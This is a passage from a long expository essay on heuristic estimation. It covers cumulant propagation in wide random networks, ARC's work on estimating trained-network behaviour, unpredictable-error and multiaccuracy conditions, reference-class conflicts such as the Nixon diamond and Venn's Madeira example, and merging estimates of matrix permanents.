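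These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage is smaller when measured in running time, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the algorithms are often slower than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

### When refinement is safe on average

In the A + B + C example, each estimate is a conditional expectation, the average of the total over all the cases that fit what we know, so refining it is as safe on average as dividing a reference class. The running totals for the ten events aren't averages of this kind.

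Cumulants can go wrong in the same way. Suppose X has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and we want the average of (100X − X³)². Multiplying out the square gives:

10,000E[X²] − 200E[X⁴] + E[X⁶]

If we treat X as normal, the averages of X⁴ and X⁶ are 3 and 15, and the estimate is 9,415. Now suppose we learn that the fourth-order cumulant is 100 and that the third- and fifth-order ones are 0. The average of X⁴ becomes 103. If we presume that the sixth-order cumulant is 0, the average of X⁶ becomes 1,515, and the estimate falls to −9,085, which is impossible for a square. (Christiano and colleagues, whose example this is, give −8,485 because they use 100 for the average of X⁴.)

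It was reasonable to presume that the sixth-order cumulant was zero before we learned the fourth, but not afterwards. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that when the variance is 1 and the average of X⁴ is 103, the average of X⁶ must be at least 103², or 10,609. A conditional expectation would take this into account automatically, since it averages only over distributions that fit all the known facts, but cumulant propagation keeps the default of zero.

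Adding detail can still improve an estimate that is not a conditional expectation. It does so in wide random networks, because the omitted cumulants shrink as the width grows. But this argument requires showing that the omitted terms are small for the networks in question. The proof by Wu and colleagues concerns the average error over random weights, and an ARC researcher says only that tracking more cumulants improves the estimate for "most" settings of the weights. Neither guarantees an improvement for a trained network, because its weights are not a typical random draw.

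### Networks after training

Training adjusts the weights until they do something useful, so particular high-order cumulants can become much more important than they are in a random network. Tracking every cumulant up to a high enough order isn't practical, because a single layer of width 256 has more than 10¹⁷ different tenth-order cumulants.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects an estimator for trained networks to need "advice", extra information about which high-order terms to track. A separate algorithm would update the advice at each step of training. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the updates as the inductive step. ARC has proposed describing the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but doubts that this works in quite that form.

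Advice would not remove the danger of stopping early. An estimator that tracks only a few selected terms still needs a sensible default for the others, as shown by the earlier estimate of −1.2 for the average of a square.

In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation at K = 2 to estimate how far apart the two networks' outputs were. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on sampled inputs. One possible reason is that the method's guarantees cover only random networks. Another is that its estimates have bias but no variance. Sampling errors differ from one training step to the next and partly cancel, whereas the errors of cumulant propagation can keep pushing training in the same direction.

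Earlier results for trained networks were also mixed. In 2025, Gabriel Wu used simpler methods of this family to estimate the probability of language model outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to detect. The methods did much better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. For a small network trained on a toy task, an estimate of the network's accuracy often worked better as a training target than the standard measure of error.

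In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on the algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd says the ultimate goal is methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

For now, the only way to find out how often a large trained model succeeds at a task is to run it. For example, *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, notes that anyone can measure how many simple maths problems OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can predict the number by analysing how the model works. ARC is betting that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing that behaviour by training, though the director thinks the chance of this is below 50%. The ARC researcher admits that the group does not yet fully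 understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure that explains a network's behaviour and using it in an estimate, and says that continued failure on simple models would be a "huge red flag".

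## Requiring that an estimator cannot predict its own errors

Refining an estimate is safe on average if each version of it is a conditional expectation. A heuristic estimator can't meet that condition, because a mathematical quantity has only one value. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) instead require an estimator to share one feature of conditional expectations, which is that it cannot predict its own errors. They call this the principle of unpredictable errors. If an estimator can predict that a further argument will raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already.

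The earlier running totals for the ten events violate this principle. The first total is the sum of the individual probabilities, and the second step can only subtract from it, so the estimator can predict that the total will fall.

The principle is modelled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, under which your best forecast of your own later forecast is your current one. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a doctor who doesn't yet know which form of the disease a patient has puts the chance of recovery at 60%. A test will change this to 90% for the 40% of patients with the mild form, and to 40% for the rest. The average of the later figures is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%. If it were 65%, the doctor should be using 65% before the test.

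### Iterated estimation

The simplest formal version of the principle is a property called iterated estimation:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), whenever Π′ ⊆ Π

Here Y is the quantity, Π is a set of arguments, and Π′ ⊆ Π means that every argument in Π′ is also in Π. The inner G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y based on the full set. The outer G is an estimate of that number, treated as unknown, based on the arguments in Π′ alone. It must equal the estimate of Y based on Π′.

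Let Y be the earlier sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120. We presume each unknown digit to be 4.5, so the estimate of Y starts at 90. Let π₁₀₁ be a proof of the digit for √101. Before reading the proof, we know only that the new estimate will be 85.5 plus a digit from 0 to 9. These ten possible estimates average 90, as iterated estimation requires.

The proof moves the estimate to 90.5. An estimator that has π₁₀₁ but not π₁₀₂ should then predict that its next estimate will also be 90.5, although π₁₀₂ will return the estimate to 90.

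Neyman (2024) notes in the doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that the property may seem doubtful because the outer G must be "blinded" to extra arguments such as π₁₀₂, even though they are part of the expression it is estimating. Neyman answers that an estimator should work only from the arguments it receives. The expression G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) is a computer program with no inputs, and the outer G should treat it like any other program that nobody has run yet.

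### Error orthogonality

Iterated estimation rules out errors that are predictably too high or too low on average, but an error can also depend on information the estimator already has. Suppose a faulty estimator adjusts its estimate of the total twice as much as it should after seeing each digit. If the digit for √101 is 9, it raises the estimate by 9 instead of 4.5, and if the digit is 0, it lowers the estimate by 9. These adjustments average zero, so the starting estimate of 90 satisfies iterated estimation. But the new estimate is too high whenever the digit is high and too low whenever the digit is low.

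The second property, error orthogonality, excludes this:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, whenever Π₁ ⊆ Π and Π₂ ⊆ Π

The first factor, Y − G(Y | Π), is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is an estimate of any quantity X, based on some or all of the same arguments. The outer G estimates the product of the two from the arguments in Π₂, which also come from Π. An estimate of 0 for the product means that the estimate of X does not help predict the error.

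Let X be the digit for √101, let Π and Π₁ both contain only π₁₀₁, and let Π₂ be empty. A sound estimator's error is the sum of the other nineteen digits minus 85.5. This averages 0 whatever the digit for √101 is, so the product also averages 0. The faulty estimator's error averages 4.5 minus the digit, so the product averages −8.25, which is minus the variance of a random digit.

The conditions on Π₁ and Π₂ are essential. Suppose Π and Π₁ are empty, but Π₂ contains π₁₀₁. The outer G then uses a fact that the inner estimates lack. It estimates Y as 90.5, while the inner estimate of Y is 90 and the inner estimate of X is 4.5. Its estimate of the product is therefore 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 instead of 0. This is not a flaw in the estimator, because later information can always expose an error in an earlier estimate.

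Orthogonality also fails if only Π₁ contains π₁₀₁. When the digit is high, the estimate of X is high and the total is probably above 90, so the product averages 8.25.

Error orthogonality generalises iterated estimation if setting X to the constant 1 removes the second factor. This requires the outer G to treat the nested expression G(1 | Π₁) as equal to 1, and Christiano and colleagues point out that their other properties do not guarantee this.

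### What the properties would secure

Together with linearity, error orthogonality would justify letting a finer estimate override a coarser one. Write A for the coarse estimate G(Y | Π′) and B for the finer estimate G(Y | Π). The coarse estimate's error is the finer one's error plus the distance between the two estimates:

Y − A = (Y − B) + (B − A)

Now square both sides and estimate each term from the arguments in Π′. The cross term is 2(Y − B)(B − A). It multiplies the finer estimate's error by two estimates that use only arguments from Π, so error orthogonality makes it 0. This leaves:

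G((Y − A)² | Π′) = G((Y − B)² | Π′) + G((B − A)² | Π′)

The squared error should therefore fall by the expected square of the change. In the digits example, the expected squared error is 20 × 8.25 = 165 with no arguments and 19 × 8.25 = 156.75 after one proof. The formula has the same form as the one for reference classes, where dividing a class reduced the average error by the variance of the group frequencies.

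This is a reduction only if the estimate of the square (B − A)² is not negative. Cumulant propagation sometimes gives negative estimates for squares, so an estimator with unpredictable errors would also need to respect proofs.

Neither property promises an improvement in each case. The true total is 78, so the first proof moves the estimate slightly further from the truth. If we go through the square roots in order, the estimate wanders a good deal before it gets there:

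| Digits proved | Estimate | Distance from 78 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 12 |
| 1 | 90.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 77.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 90 | 12 |
| 20 | 78 | 0 |

Somebody who stopped after seven proofs would have a better estimate than somebody who stopped after sixteen.

An estimator with both properties can still make errors that other people can foresee. Suppose an estimator assumes that digits average 7. Its first estimate is 140, and its best guess of its estimate after one proof is also 140. If it treats the digits as unrelated, it can satisfy both properties, although anyone who knows that digits average about 4.5 can foresee that the estimate will fall. ARC describes the two properties as mainly "soundness" conditions, which keep an estimator's outputs consistent with one another.

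Another gap is that someone can choose which arguments to supply. If they supply proofs only for the digits that are 5 or more, the estimate will rise from 90 to 109.5, and anyone who knew about the selection could have predicted that rise.

### Two difficulties

A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special case. Whenever the quantity has the form G(Y | Π) and the supplied arguments Π′ are part of Π, the program returns G(Y | Π′). The equation then holds no matter how bad the estimates are.

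Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how an estimator works in general. They compare this with a proof checker and the statement "if this checker accepts P as a proof of C, then C is true". Every such statement about a sound checker has a proof, but the checker should verify that proof instead of automatically accepting all statements of this form. They leave open whether the special case is compatible with linearity and respect for proofs.

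The other difficulty is that the properties imply very little about simple inputs. Linearity is easy to test, because if the estimates of X and Y are 3 and 4, the estimate of X + Y must be 7. But even the simplest equation that follows from iterated estimation contains the estimator's own code as part of the quantity to estimate, so it is little help to someone still writing that code. In the digits example, it doesn't even give the designer a reason to start at 90 rather than 140.

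### Accuracy over a distribution of problems

Christiano and colleagues therefore try replacing the outer G with an ordinary average over many problems. Let D be a probability distribution over problems, f(Y) the estimate for problem Y, and X a predictor, meaning a number that we can calculate from the problem. The estimate is X-accurate over D if:

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0

Here E is the average over problems drawn from D. If X is the constant 1, the condition requires the errors to average zero. If X is f(Y), it requires the product of the error and the estimate to average zero, and f is called self-accurate. An estimate is multiaccurate for a set of predictors if it is accurate for each of them. The term comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes predictions that appear unbiased on a chosen set of statistical tests.

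Accuracy rules out the estimator that assumes an average digit of 7. If D consists of many similar sums of twenty digits, their average is about 90, so an estimate of 140 for each is not 1-accurate.

In one of the paper's examples, each problem has the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Here are four possible estimates:

| Estimate | 1-accurate | c₁-accurate | Self-accurate | Average squared error |
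|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3c₂ | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| 2c₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 6c₂ | Yes | Yes | No | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The name "accuracy" is a little misleading, because 2c₁ passes all three tests but has more than twice the squared error of 3c₂, which fails one. The tests detect whether a particular kind of correction would help. ARC describes passing as having "the right amount of X".

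To see why, add c times X to an estimate f, where c is any constant. The average squared error becomes:

E[(Y − f)²] − 2c·E[(Y − f)X] + c²·E[X²]

If f is X-accurate, the middle term is zero, and any c other than zero can only increase the error. If f is not X-accurate, the error is smallest when c = E[(Y − f)X] / E[X²], and this choice improves on f. For the estimate 3c₂ with c₁ as the predictor, this gives c = 2, and adding 2c₁ produces the exact answer. Christiano and colleagues prove more generally that an estimate is multiaccurate exactly when adding a linear combination of the predictors cannot improve it.

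An estimate is self-accurate if multiplying it by a constant cannot reduce its average squared error. The estimate 2c₁ + 6c₂ is not self-accurate because it gives c₂ too much weight. Multiplying it by 0.55 cuts its average squared error from 9 to 0.9.

Shrinkage makes the same kind of correction. If we measure each group's relapse rate as a distance from the broad rate, the raw sample rates are not self-accurate across groups, but the rates shrunk with the best weight are.

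Machine learning researchers use failures of accuracy to improve predictions. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) describes a standard procedure in which each round finds a test correlated with the remaining error and uses it to reduce the squared error. Linear regression does this in one step because, as *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) proves, a least-squares estimate is accurate for every predictor it uses and for itself.

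To apply the definition to a heuristic estimator, we have to treat an argument as a program that runs on each problem, because one fixed calculation cannot be relevant to every problem in D. The estimator is X-accurate if some short argument makes its estimates X-accurate and they remain so whatever other arguments it receives. "Short" means that the program uses roughly no more computation than calculating X would need, so it can't just compute Y. An estimator that always returned the average over D would be 1-accurate, but it could not meet this condition for a predictor that is informative about Y, so accuracy also tests whether an estimator can use the arguments it receives.

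### The choice of distribution

The main objection to accuracy is that someone has to choose D, and Christiano and colleagues concede that the choice is "seemingly arbitrary". In the example with c₁ and c₂, the estimate 2c₁ is c₁-accurate only because the two numbers are independent. If their correlation were 0.5, c₁ would help predict c₂, and the best multiple of c₁ would be 3.5 instead of 2. The problem 2 × 0.7 + 3 × (−5) could come from either distribution, and nothing in the problem determines which to use.

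This is the reference class problem again, with mathematical expressions in place of patients. The sum for √101 to √120 belongs to the class of all sums of twenty decimal digits, the class of sums of sixth digits of square roots, and many others. If D contains only this one sum, an estimator must return exactly 78 to be 1-accurate.

Christiano and colleagues want an estimate to depend on the arguments supplied, with no background distribution. They found it hard to combine several estimates accurately in two test problems, and rejected accuracy as a substitute for the original properties. They still think a good estimator should obey some formal version of the principle, but they have not found a version they find satisfactory.

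ARC has since moved to the more concrete goal of doing at least as well as random sampling, which also involves averages over a distribution. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that if an estimator had to answer only one question about a network, the accompanying explanation could just state the answer. The proposed test therefore averages the squared error over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

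A distribution is easier to justify when it describes how people produce the problems. Wu and colleagues average over random weights drawn from a distribution that programmers commonly use to initialise networks. The objection is weaker in this case than for the digits of square roots, but it becomes stronger again once training has changed the weights.

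## When neither default nor reference class is more specific

Specificity can't settle a conflict between two classes when neither contains the other. Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are typically pacifists while Republicans typically are not. Logicians call this conflict the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram. Venn's example of John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, raises the same problem with statistics, since nine in ten Englishmen get worse in Madeira but nine in ten consumptives get better.

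In such cases we could refuse to draw a conclusion, work out what follows from each side separately, give a range that covers both figures, or combine the figures into one. Logicians have mostly argued about the first two options, and philosophers of probability about the other two.

### Drawing no conclusion

A sceptical reasoner concludes neither that Nixon is a pacifist nor that he isn't. The best argument for this is that the defaults leave the question open, because "normally" doesn't specify how common exceptions are, and the right answer may depend on that. Scepticism also produces a single set of conclusions, and Touretzky and colleagues found sceptical algorithms simpler and more efficient than the alternatives.

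Being consistently sceptical is harder than it sounds. Suppose that pacifists are normally anti-military, football fans normally are not, and Nixon is also a football fan. A simple sceptic refuses to conclude that Nixon is a pacifist, which removes the argument that he is anti-military. The argument from football is then unopposed, so the sceptic concludes that he is not anti-military. But Nixon might still be a pacifist, in which case he could well be anti-military. A more careful sceptic would take that possibility into account and leave both questions undecided.

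One way to do this is to give some rejected arguments a special status, in which they establish nothing but can still block other arguments. Schlechta and Makinson say that this solves problems like the football example but gives the wrong answer in other diagrams. They also report that, under a weak technical condition, no method that works directly on the arguments with a fixed, finite number of statuses will always find exactly the conclusions that hold however the conflicts are resolved.

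### Working out each side

A credulous reasoner works with extensions, as in Reiter's default logic. Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. In *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, Horty (2002) describes two ways to use these extensions.

The reasoner can pick one extension arbitrarily and reason from it. Horty considers this sensible, and people often do it when they have conflicting information and need a coherent view. But two people with the same information could then reach opposite conclusions, so the policy doesn't determine what follows from that information.

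Alternatively, the reasoner can accept whatever appears in at least one extension. It then accepts both "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist", though never their conjunction. We can avoid the contradiction by reading each statement as "there is good reason to believe this". That is useful to know, but it doesn't tell us whether to believe that Nixon is a pacifist.

The best argument for keeping all the extensions is that they show what would follow from each way of resolving a conflict. A doctor with two possible diagnoses, for example, may want to know which treatments suit both. But the number of extensions can grow very quickly. Twenty unrelated conflicts like Nixon's produce 2²⁰ extensions, more than a million. Schlechta and Makinson note that finding what all the extensions have in common is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

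### Conclusions that hold on either side

Many sceptics accept a conclusion if every extension contains it. Matthew Ginsberg's example adds hawks and doves to the Nixon diamond. Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, and both hawks and doves hold extreme views about military force. Nixon therefore has extreme views in both extensions, but for opposite reasons. *On Floating Conclusions* (Schuster, Broersen and Prakken, 2023) uses the term "floating conclusion" for a conclusion shared by contradictory lines of reasoning.

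Horty argues that a sceptic may reasonably reject such conclusions. In a version of his main example, Dan's dying parents have half a million dollars each. Dan wants to put a large deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit unless he inherits from at least one of them. His brother writes, "Father is leaving his money to me, and Mother is leaving hers to you." His sister writes, "Mother is leaving her money to me, and Father is leaving his to you." Both siblings are extremely reliable, but they can't both be right.

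If either letter is right, Dan inherits half a million dollars. But one letter must be wrong, so both may be, and then he would get nothing. Horty reports that most people who hear the story are suspicious of the conclusion that Dan will inherit. He asks whether Dan should be less confident after the second letter than he was after the first. If so, floating conclusions are less secure than conclusions with a single unopposed argument.

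The answer depends on how the siblings make mistakes. Each parent either leaves Dan the money or doesn't, so there are four possible arrangements. Suppose these are equally likely at first, each letter has a 95% chance of being right, and a wrong letter is equally likely to describe any of the other three. The brother's letter alone gives Dan a 98.3% chance of inheriting something. If the siblings' errors are independent, the sister's letter raises this to 99.1%. But if each sibling knows their own inheritance and is only guessing about Dan's, the father's money goes to the brother, the mother's goes to the sister, and Dan gets nothing.

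This supports the reply in Prakken's *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* that Horty's examples rely on unstated information, for example that people who contradict each other may both be less credible. If we state this as a rule, it defeats the conclusion about Dan, and floating conclusions can remain a reasonable default elsewhere. Prakken's own example is Brygt Rykkje, who is presumably Dutch because he was born in Holland and presumably Norwegian because of his name. Dutch and Norwegian people normally like ice skating, so he probably does too.

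Two of Horty's other examples also fit this reply. People normally live in the city where they work, and normally live in the same city as their spouse. Mary works in Vancouver and her spouse lives in Toronto, so she probably lives in one of those cities. Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her spouse works in Alexandria, Virginia. They could easily live between the two, in Washington. The same defaults apply to both women, but we draw different conclusions because we know how far apart the cities are.

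### Why the overlap is open

The statistical problem provides more information because it includes frequencies. Suppose that 90 of a clinic's 100 patients with a rash have a certain infection, as do 140 of its 350 patients with a fever. The frequency of infection is therefore r = 90% for patients with a rash and s = 40% for patients with a fever. A new patient has both symptoms.

As in Venn's example, the frequency among patients with both symptoms depends on who belongs to both groups:

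- If the only patients with both symptoms are the 10 uninfected patients with a rash, the frequency is 0.
- If the only patients with both symptoms are the 90 infected patients with a rash, the frequency is 100%.
- If 10 infected and 10 uninfected patients have both symptoms, the frequency is 50%.

None of these choices changes r or s. The same construction works for any r and s between 0 and 100% if the groups are large enough. It fails at 0% or 100% because, for example, if every patient with a rash were infected, every patient with both symptoms would be too.

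Reichenbach's advice to collect more data is good for a clinic that can wait, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide today.

### Kyburg's intervals

Kyburg's answer for the new patient is the interval from 40% to 90%. The case for this answer is that it shows how much the statistics disagree and needs no assumption about how the two symptoms are related. An interval can also be enough for a decision. If a treatment is worth giving whenever the probability of infection is above 30%, a doctor who accepts the interval can give it.

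With more than two classes, the interval can become very wide. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg imagine a hungry person who finds some soft red berries in a certain region on a rainy day and knows how often each kind of berry is good to eat:

| Class | Share good to eat |
|---|---|
| Red berries | 70–90% |
| Berries picked on rainy days | 30–50% |
| Berries from this region | 70–75% |
| Soft berries | 35–45% |

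Kyburg's earlier method gives 30–90%, which covers all four intervals. The revised method first drops every interval that contains a narrower one. This removes the interval for red berries, which contains the one for berries from this region, and the interval for rainy days, which contains the one for soft berries. The remaining two give 35–75%.

The improvement can be much larger. For the intervals 30–40%, 0–50%, 40–70% and 40–100%, the earlier method gives a useless 0–100%, while the revised one gives 30–70%. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg argue that vague evidence should not weaken a conclusion drawn from stronger evidence when the two agree. They admit that dropping the wider intervals conflicts with the ideal of using all available information.

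### Combining the frequencies into one number

To get a single number, we need an assumption about how the classes are related. A common one is that they are independent given the outcome. In the clinic, this means that among infected patients, a rash is equally common in those with and without a fever, and likewise among uninfected patients. The symptoms can still be related across all the clinic's patients, because the infection may cause both.

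We also need the base rate a, the share of all patients who have the infection. Suppose the clinic has N patients, of whom R have a rash and F have a fever. The rule then follows in three steps:

1. There are aN infected patients, of whom rR have a rash and sF have a fever. By independence, the number of infected patients with both symptoms is rR × sF / (aN).
2. There are (1 − a)N uninfected patients. By the same reasoning, the number of them with both symptoms is (1 − r)R × (1 − s)F / ((1 − a)N).
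3. The frequency of infection among patients with both symptoms is the first number divided by the sum of the two. R, F and N cancel.

After we multiply the top and bottom by a(1 − a), this leaves:

rs(1 − a) / (rs(1 − a) + a(1 − r)(1 − s))

The result depends heavily on the base rate. For a clinic with 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are:

| Base rate a | Infected, both symptoms | Uninfected, both symptoms | Combined frequency |
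|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.75 | 10.5 | 60% |
| 50% | 25.2 | 4.2 | 86% |
| 30% | 42 | 3 | 93% |

If 80% of all patients are infected, a fever is evidence against infection, because only 40% of patients with a fever are infected. If only 30% of all patients are infected, a fever is evidence for infection, and so is a rash, since 90% of patients with a rash are infected. Together the two symptoms make infection more likely than either does alone, so the probability of infection given both is above 90%.

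The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of infected patients divided by the number of uninfected ones. We multiply the odds for the two classes and divide by the odds for everyone. At a base rate of 30%, this gives 9 × 2/3 ÷ 3/7 = 14 infected patients for every uninfected one.

For John Smith, r is 90% and s is 10%, so the formula reduces to 1 − a. If 80% of all visitors to Madeira improve, his chance of improving is only 20%, because being consumptive raises the chance from 80% to 90%, but being English lowers it from 80% to 10%. If only 30% of visitors improve, his chance is 70%. Venn's two figures offset each other only when the base rate is 50%, although they look evenly balanced.

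The rule also helps explain why the Nixon diamond is hard to settle. If the base rate of pacifism is 50%, and 99% of Quakers and 0.1% of Republicans are pacifists, the chance that a Quaker Republican is a pacifist is about 9%. If the figures for Quakers and Republicans are instead 99.9% and 1%, the chance is about 91%. Both pairs of figures fit the defaults that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't. Even if we assume independence and a base rate, the defaults don't contain enough information to decide whether Nixon is a pacifist, which is a good argument for scepticism.

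### What this means for intervals

Under the independence assumption, the combined frequency lies between r and s only if the base rate does. Kyburg's interval for the clinic therefore contains the combined frequency when the base rate is between 40% and 90%, but not when it is 30%. At that base rate the combined frequency is 93%, which may be the best estimate, but the seemingly cautious interval excludes it.

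The problem is worse when the two classes have the same frequency. If both frequencies are exactly 50%, Kyburg's answer is also exactly 50%, although we know nothing about the overlap. The combination rule gives 1 − a, or 70% if the base rate a is 30%. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg acknowledge that a frequency can be high in two classes and very low in their intersection. The interval is therefore better understood as a summary of what the separate statistics support than as a limit on the frequency in the overlap. Narrowing it, as in the berries example, makes the summary more useful but excludes more of the possible frequencies.

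### Pollock's case for combining

In *Probable Probabilities*, Pollock (2007) argues that we can make a reasonable estimate even though probability theory allows any value from 0 to 1. He treats independence as a default, much like the presumption of independence in the earlier estimates of primes.

Pollock justifies the combination rule by counting sets. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, quotes a simple case. A set of 10 million objects has subsets of every size from 0 to 10 million, but 99% of the subsets have between about 4,996,000 and 5,004,000 members. The same counting applies to overlaps. In almost all the ways of choosing two classes and an outcome from a very large population, with the frequencies r, s and a fixed, the frequency in the overlap is very close to the rule's result.

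Thorn objects in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that some of the results are peculiar. If r and s are both 50% and the base rate is 1%, the rule gives 99%. But this is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that for each of two tests, half of the people who test positive have it. If the tests make independent errors, someone who tests positive on both almost certainly has the disease.

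The objection is stronger against Pollock's choice of population, which is the set of all objects. Suppose that half the veterans and half the farmers in a country own guns, and we want to estimate what percentage of farmers who are veterans own guns. Hardly any objects in the world own guns, so the rule would give nearly 100%. But veterans and farmers both differ from other objects mostly because they are adult people, and the rule counts this difference twice. If we use the country's adults as the population and 30% of them own guns, the answer is 70%. The base rate therefore needs a reference class of its own, and the narrowest known class that contains both groups seems a sensible choice.

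Known facts can also override the rule. In another of Thorn's examples, everyone belongs to at least one of two classes, the frequency in each class is 1/2, and the base rate is 2/3. The rule gives 1/3 for the overlap. But suppose there are 300 people, with 200 in each class and therefore 100 in both. The outcome occurs in 200 people altogether and in 100 members of each class, so it can't occur in anyone who belongs to both. Thorn notes that the true frequency in the overlap must be 0 in any case of this kind.

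### Combining without a base rate

Thorn's own solution pairs members of the two classes and keeps only the pairs that agree on the outcome, as Loui's program did with baseball games. It doesn't use a base rate, but the resulting formula is the combination rule with a base rate of 50%. Kyburg once endorsed Loui's approach but later gave it up, and Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg say that versions of it have clear counterexamples. Thorn defends the pairing method by appealing to specificity. The pairs meet the conditions for both classes and also agree on the outcome, so they form a more specific class than either. We can also calculate the exact frequency of the outcome among the pairs without any data on the overlap between the two classes.

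However, the same method can support other answers. If r is 75% and s is 25%, pairing members of the two classes gives 50%. But matching each member of the first class with two members of the second gives 25%, and these groups of three are more specific than the pairs. Thorn replies that for any set of three we can define a still more specific one that restores the 50%, and that a limit on the size of the groups stops this from going on forever. We need such a limit anyway, because pairing a single class with itself would turn a frequency of 60% into 69%.

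This answers the technical objection, but the pairs still contain no information about people in both classes. Thorn calls it "more or less indubitable" that frequencies like Venn's 90% and 10% should give 50%. That seems right if we know nothing about the base rate. But if we know that 80% of all visitors to Madeira improve, it seems wrong to ignore how much worse Englishmen do than other visitors.

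Bacchus, Grove, Halpern and Koller derive Thorn's formula in a different way in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*. Their "random worlds" method treats all possible worlds that fit the known statistics as equally likely. The probability of a statement is the share of those worlds in which it is true. They prove that if the overlap is very small compared with both classes, this method gives Dempster's rule, an established formula for combining independent evidence. In this case, Dempster's rule is the same as Thorn's formula.

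The overlap must be small because otherwise the formula can count the same evidence twice. Suppose two classes each have a frequency of 90% and contain almost exactly the same people. The second class then adds almost no evidence. The formula gives 99%, but the frequency in the overlap must be close to 90%, because the overlap is nearly the whole of each class. A doctor can often check for a large overlap by counting how many patients have both symptoms, even without knowing which of them are infected.

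### Wallmann's objection to arbitrary classes

Wallmann argues that counting arbitrary sets is the wrong way to justify an estimate. If 25% of a group of 1,000 people have some trait, then in about 95% of all possible subsets of 100, between 17% and 33% have it. Real reference classes vary much more. Smoking rates in the United States, for example, differ widely by age, education and poverty. People choose classes like these because they expect them to be causally related to the outcome, and they are often right.

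This objection applies more to Pollock's near-certainty about the overlap than to the estimate itself. The combination rule may still give a sensible first guess, but we should expect the true frequency to differ from it by more than Pollock's counting suggests. Wallmann proposes studying the classes people actually use and measuring how much the frequencies in their subclasses vary. He calls the result a natural distribution and would use it as the starting point for a Bayesian analysis of data from the narrower class. His paper deals with a class inside a broader one, but the overlap of two classes lies inside both, so the same approach could work here. He leaves open how to find these distributions in practice.

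Suppose the combined estimate for patients with a rash and a fever is 86%, and such estimates are typically wrong by about 10 percentage points. The clinic then tests 16 patients with both symptoms and finds that 8 are infected. The shrinkage formula gives these patients a weight of about 0.39, which lowers the estimate to about 72%. If we took Pollock's counting literally for a very large population, we would already be almost certain of 86%, and the 16 patients would hardly change the estimate.

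## Merging heuristic explanations when neither refines the other

Mathematical estimates can conflict in the same way as the clinic's statistics. One proof settles a question, but heuristic arguments can disagree, which is why Christiano and colleagues (2022) let a heuristic estimator take several arguments at once. If Alice has a reason to think a statement is true and Bob has a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to weigh both. When one argument refines the other, the finer estimate can replace the coarser one. Otherwise we need a merge, a single estimate formed from both.

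### The permanent of a matrix

In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues try out merges on the permanent of a matrix. To find the permanent of a square table of numbers, choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, and multiply them together. Then add up the products for every possible choice. A 2×2 matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row allows two choices, so its permanent is:

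ad + bc

Suppose the rows of a matrix are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job that they can do.

The permanent of an n×n matrix is the sum of n! products, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products for a 20×20 matrix. The determinant differs only in subtracting some of these products, and computers can calculate it quickly even for large matrices. Nobody knows a fast way to calculate the permanent exactly.

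### Row shuffles and column shuffles

Take the matrix with 3 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. Its permanent is 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Three simple arguments give estimates of it, and each presumes that some of the choices are independent:

- **Row sum.** Choose one entry from each row, but ignore the rule that the columns must differ. The estimate is n!/nⁿ times the product of the row sums, or ½ × 4 × 2 = 4.
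- **Column sum.** Choose one entry from each column, but ignore the rule about rows. The estimate is n!/nⁿ times the product of the column sums, or ½ × 5 × 1 = 2.5.
- **Matrix sum.** Ignore both rules. The estimate is n!/n²ⁿ times the nth power of the sum of all the entries, or ⅛ × 6² = 4.5.

Each estimate is also the average permanent of a class of matrices. Shuffling the entries within each row gives four matrices with permanents of 2, 6, 6 and 2, which average 4. Shuffling within each column gives permanents of 2, 3, 3 and 2, which average 2.5. For the matrix sum, we fill each cell with any of the four numbers and allow repeats.

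| Class of matrices | Number of matrices | Average permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Any filling from the four numbers | 256 | 4.5 |
| Row shuffles | 4 | 4 |
| Column shuffles | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both row and column shuffles | 1 | 2 |

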